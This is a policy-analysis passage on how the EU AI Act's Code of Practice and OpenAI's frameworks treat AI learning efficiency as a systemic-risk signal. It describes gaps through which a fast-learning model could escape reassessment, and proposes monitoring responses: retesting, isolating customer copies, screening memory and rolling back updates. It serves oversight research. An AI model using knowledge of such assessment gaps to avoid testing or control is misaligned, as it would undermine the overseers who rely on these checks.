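The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies that sign it can fulfil their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, including the capability "to adaptively learn new tasks".

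Companies therefore have to consider learning ability when they look for risks, but the Code does not specify how to measure it or how much would be too much. They also have to define measurable levels of capability for four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company could define such a level in terms of learning speed, but it does not have to.

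Other parts of the chapter would help more than this entry on the list. When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment. It must keep monitoring a model after release and give independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market. It also may not train on the evaluators' tests without their permission, which would help keep tasks unpublished. Its own tests must bring out at least as much of a model's ability as someone trying to misuse it could. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) is one possible method, and an evaluator who fine-tuned system B on ten examples would find out how fast it learns.

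The timing of these requirements suits fast learners less well. If a company deliberately changes a model, it has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change. If the model changes by learning on the job, the company only has to update its report within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the change. Otherwise, the most capable models need an updated report every six months, which is much longer than the three days B took to master its new skill.

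A further weakness is that a model is exempt from outside testing if the company considers it "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of quick benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm and know of no difference likely to increase the risk. Suppose a company has assessed model A and now wants to release model B, which has the same benchmark scores but learns much faster. B meets the benchmark condition. It fails the other conditions only if the company knows or suspects that B learns much faster, and Samwald and colleagues do not require companies to measure that.

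#### Company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published another framework to show how it complies with the EU Code and a California law on frontier AI, but it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

Learning efficiency is not one of OpenAI's tracked categories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considers a capability relevant to risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Fast learning alone would probably not meet these conditions, because the severity of the harm depends on what the system learns. The self-improvement category covers a possible consequence of efficient learning, but a system could learn one job after another without improving the way it learns.

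The EU AI Act, the Code and OpenAI's tracked categories set no threshold for learning efficiency. The threshold that the forum post attributes to Anthropic concerns the speed of AI research. These findings do not cover the rest of Anthropic's framework or Google DeepMind's.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Monitoring learning efficiency could raise a false alarm about a system that learns efficiently only in small, predictable worlds, as Astra might. It could also miss a system that learns very inefficiently but does great harm because its developer gave it enough practice. OpenAI's warning in August illustrates the second danger, since Astra's existing skill at breaking into computers was enough to cause concern, whatever its learning efficiency. Such monitoring can therefore add to tests of dangerous skills but cannot replace them.

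*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Commission, proposes a "dual-trigger" system that combines tests of capability with tests of safety. Learning tests and tests of dangerous skills could work together similarly. The table uses invented error rates: a learning alarm misses 40% of dangerous systems and goes off for 20% of harmless ones, while a test of dangerous skills misses 30% and goes off for 10%. It also assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently.

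| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms among harmless systems |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on the learning alarm | 40% | 20% |
| Act only on the test of dangerous skills | 30% | 10% |
| Act if either goes off | 12% | 28% |
| Act only if both go off | 58% | 2% |

The best rule depends on how burdensome the response is. If $p$ is the chance that an alarm is right, $L$ the harm that a response would prevent and $C$ the burden of responding, the response is worthwhile when $pL > C$. Suppose a response would prevent 100 units of harm. A round of retesting with a burden of one unit is worthwhile if the alarm is right more than 1% of the time, but a long suspension with a burden of 50 units needs an alarm that is right more than half of the time. Either alarm is therefore enough to justify light measures such as retesting. A learning alarm from games alone seems too weak to justify a suspension.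 A failed test of dangerous skills should still trigger its own response, even without a learning alarm, because waiting for both alarms would miss more than half of the dangerous systems.

If measured learning efficiency rises, the easiest response is to check whether it also rises on unpublished tasks outside games. If it does, the company could add learning curves to its tests of dangerous skills by giving the model a few relevant examples in a secure setting before release. It could also retest during deployment, at intervals based on how fast the model learns and how much relevant experience it receives. System B needs ten examples to master a skill and receives 100 a month, so it would need testing at least every three days, which would require automation.

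Where testing cannot keep up, the company could slow the learning. It could keep each customer's copy separate so that skills do not spread between them, and screen the material that enters a model's long-term memory. It could also save earlier versions so that it could undo an update if it found that the system had learned something dangerous. These measures have a commercial cost, because a model that learns from all its customers is more useful to each of them. The company would therefore have a strong reason to doubt any alarm that required them, and an outside organization would be better placed to judge whether the alarm was real.
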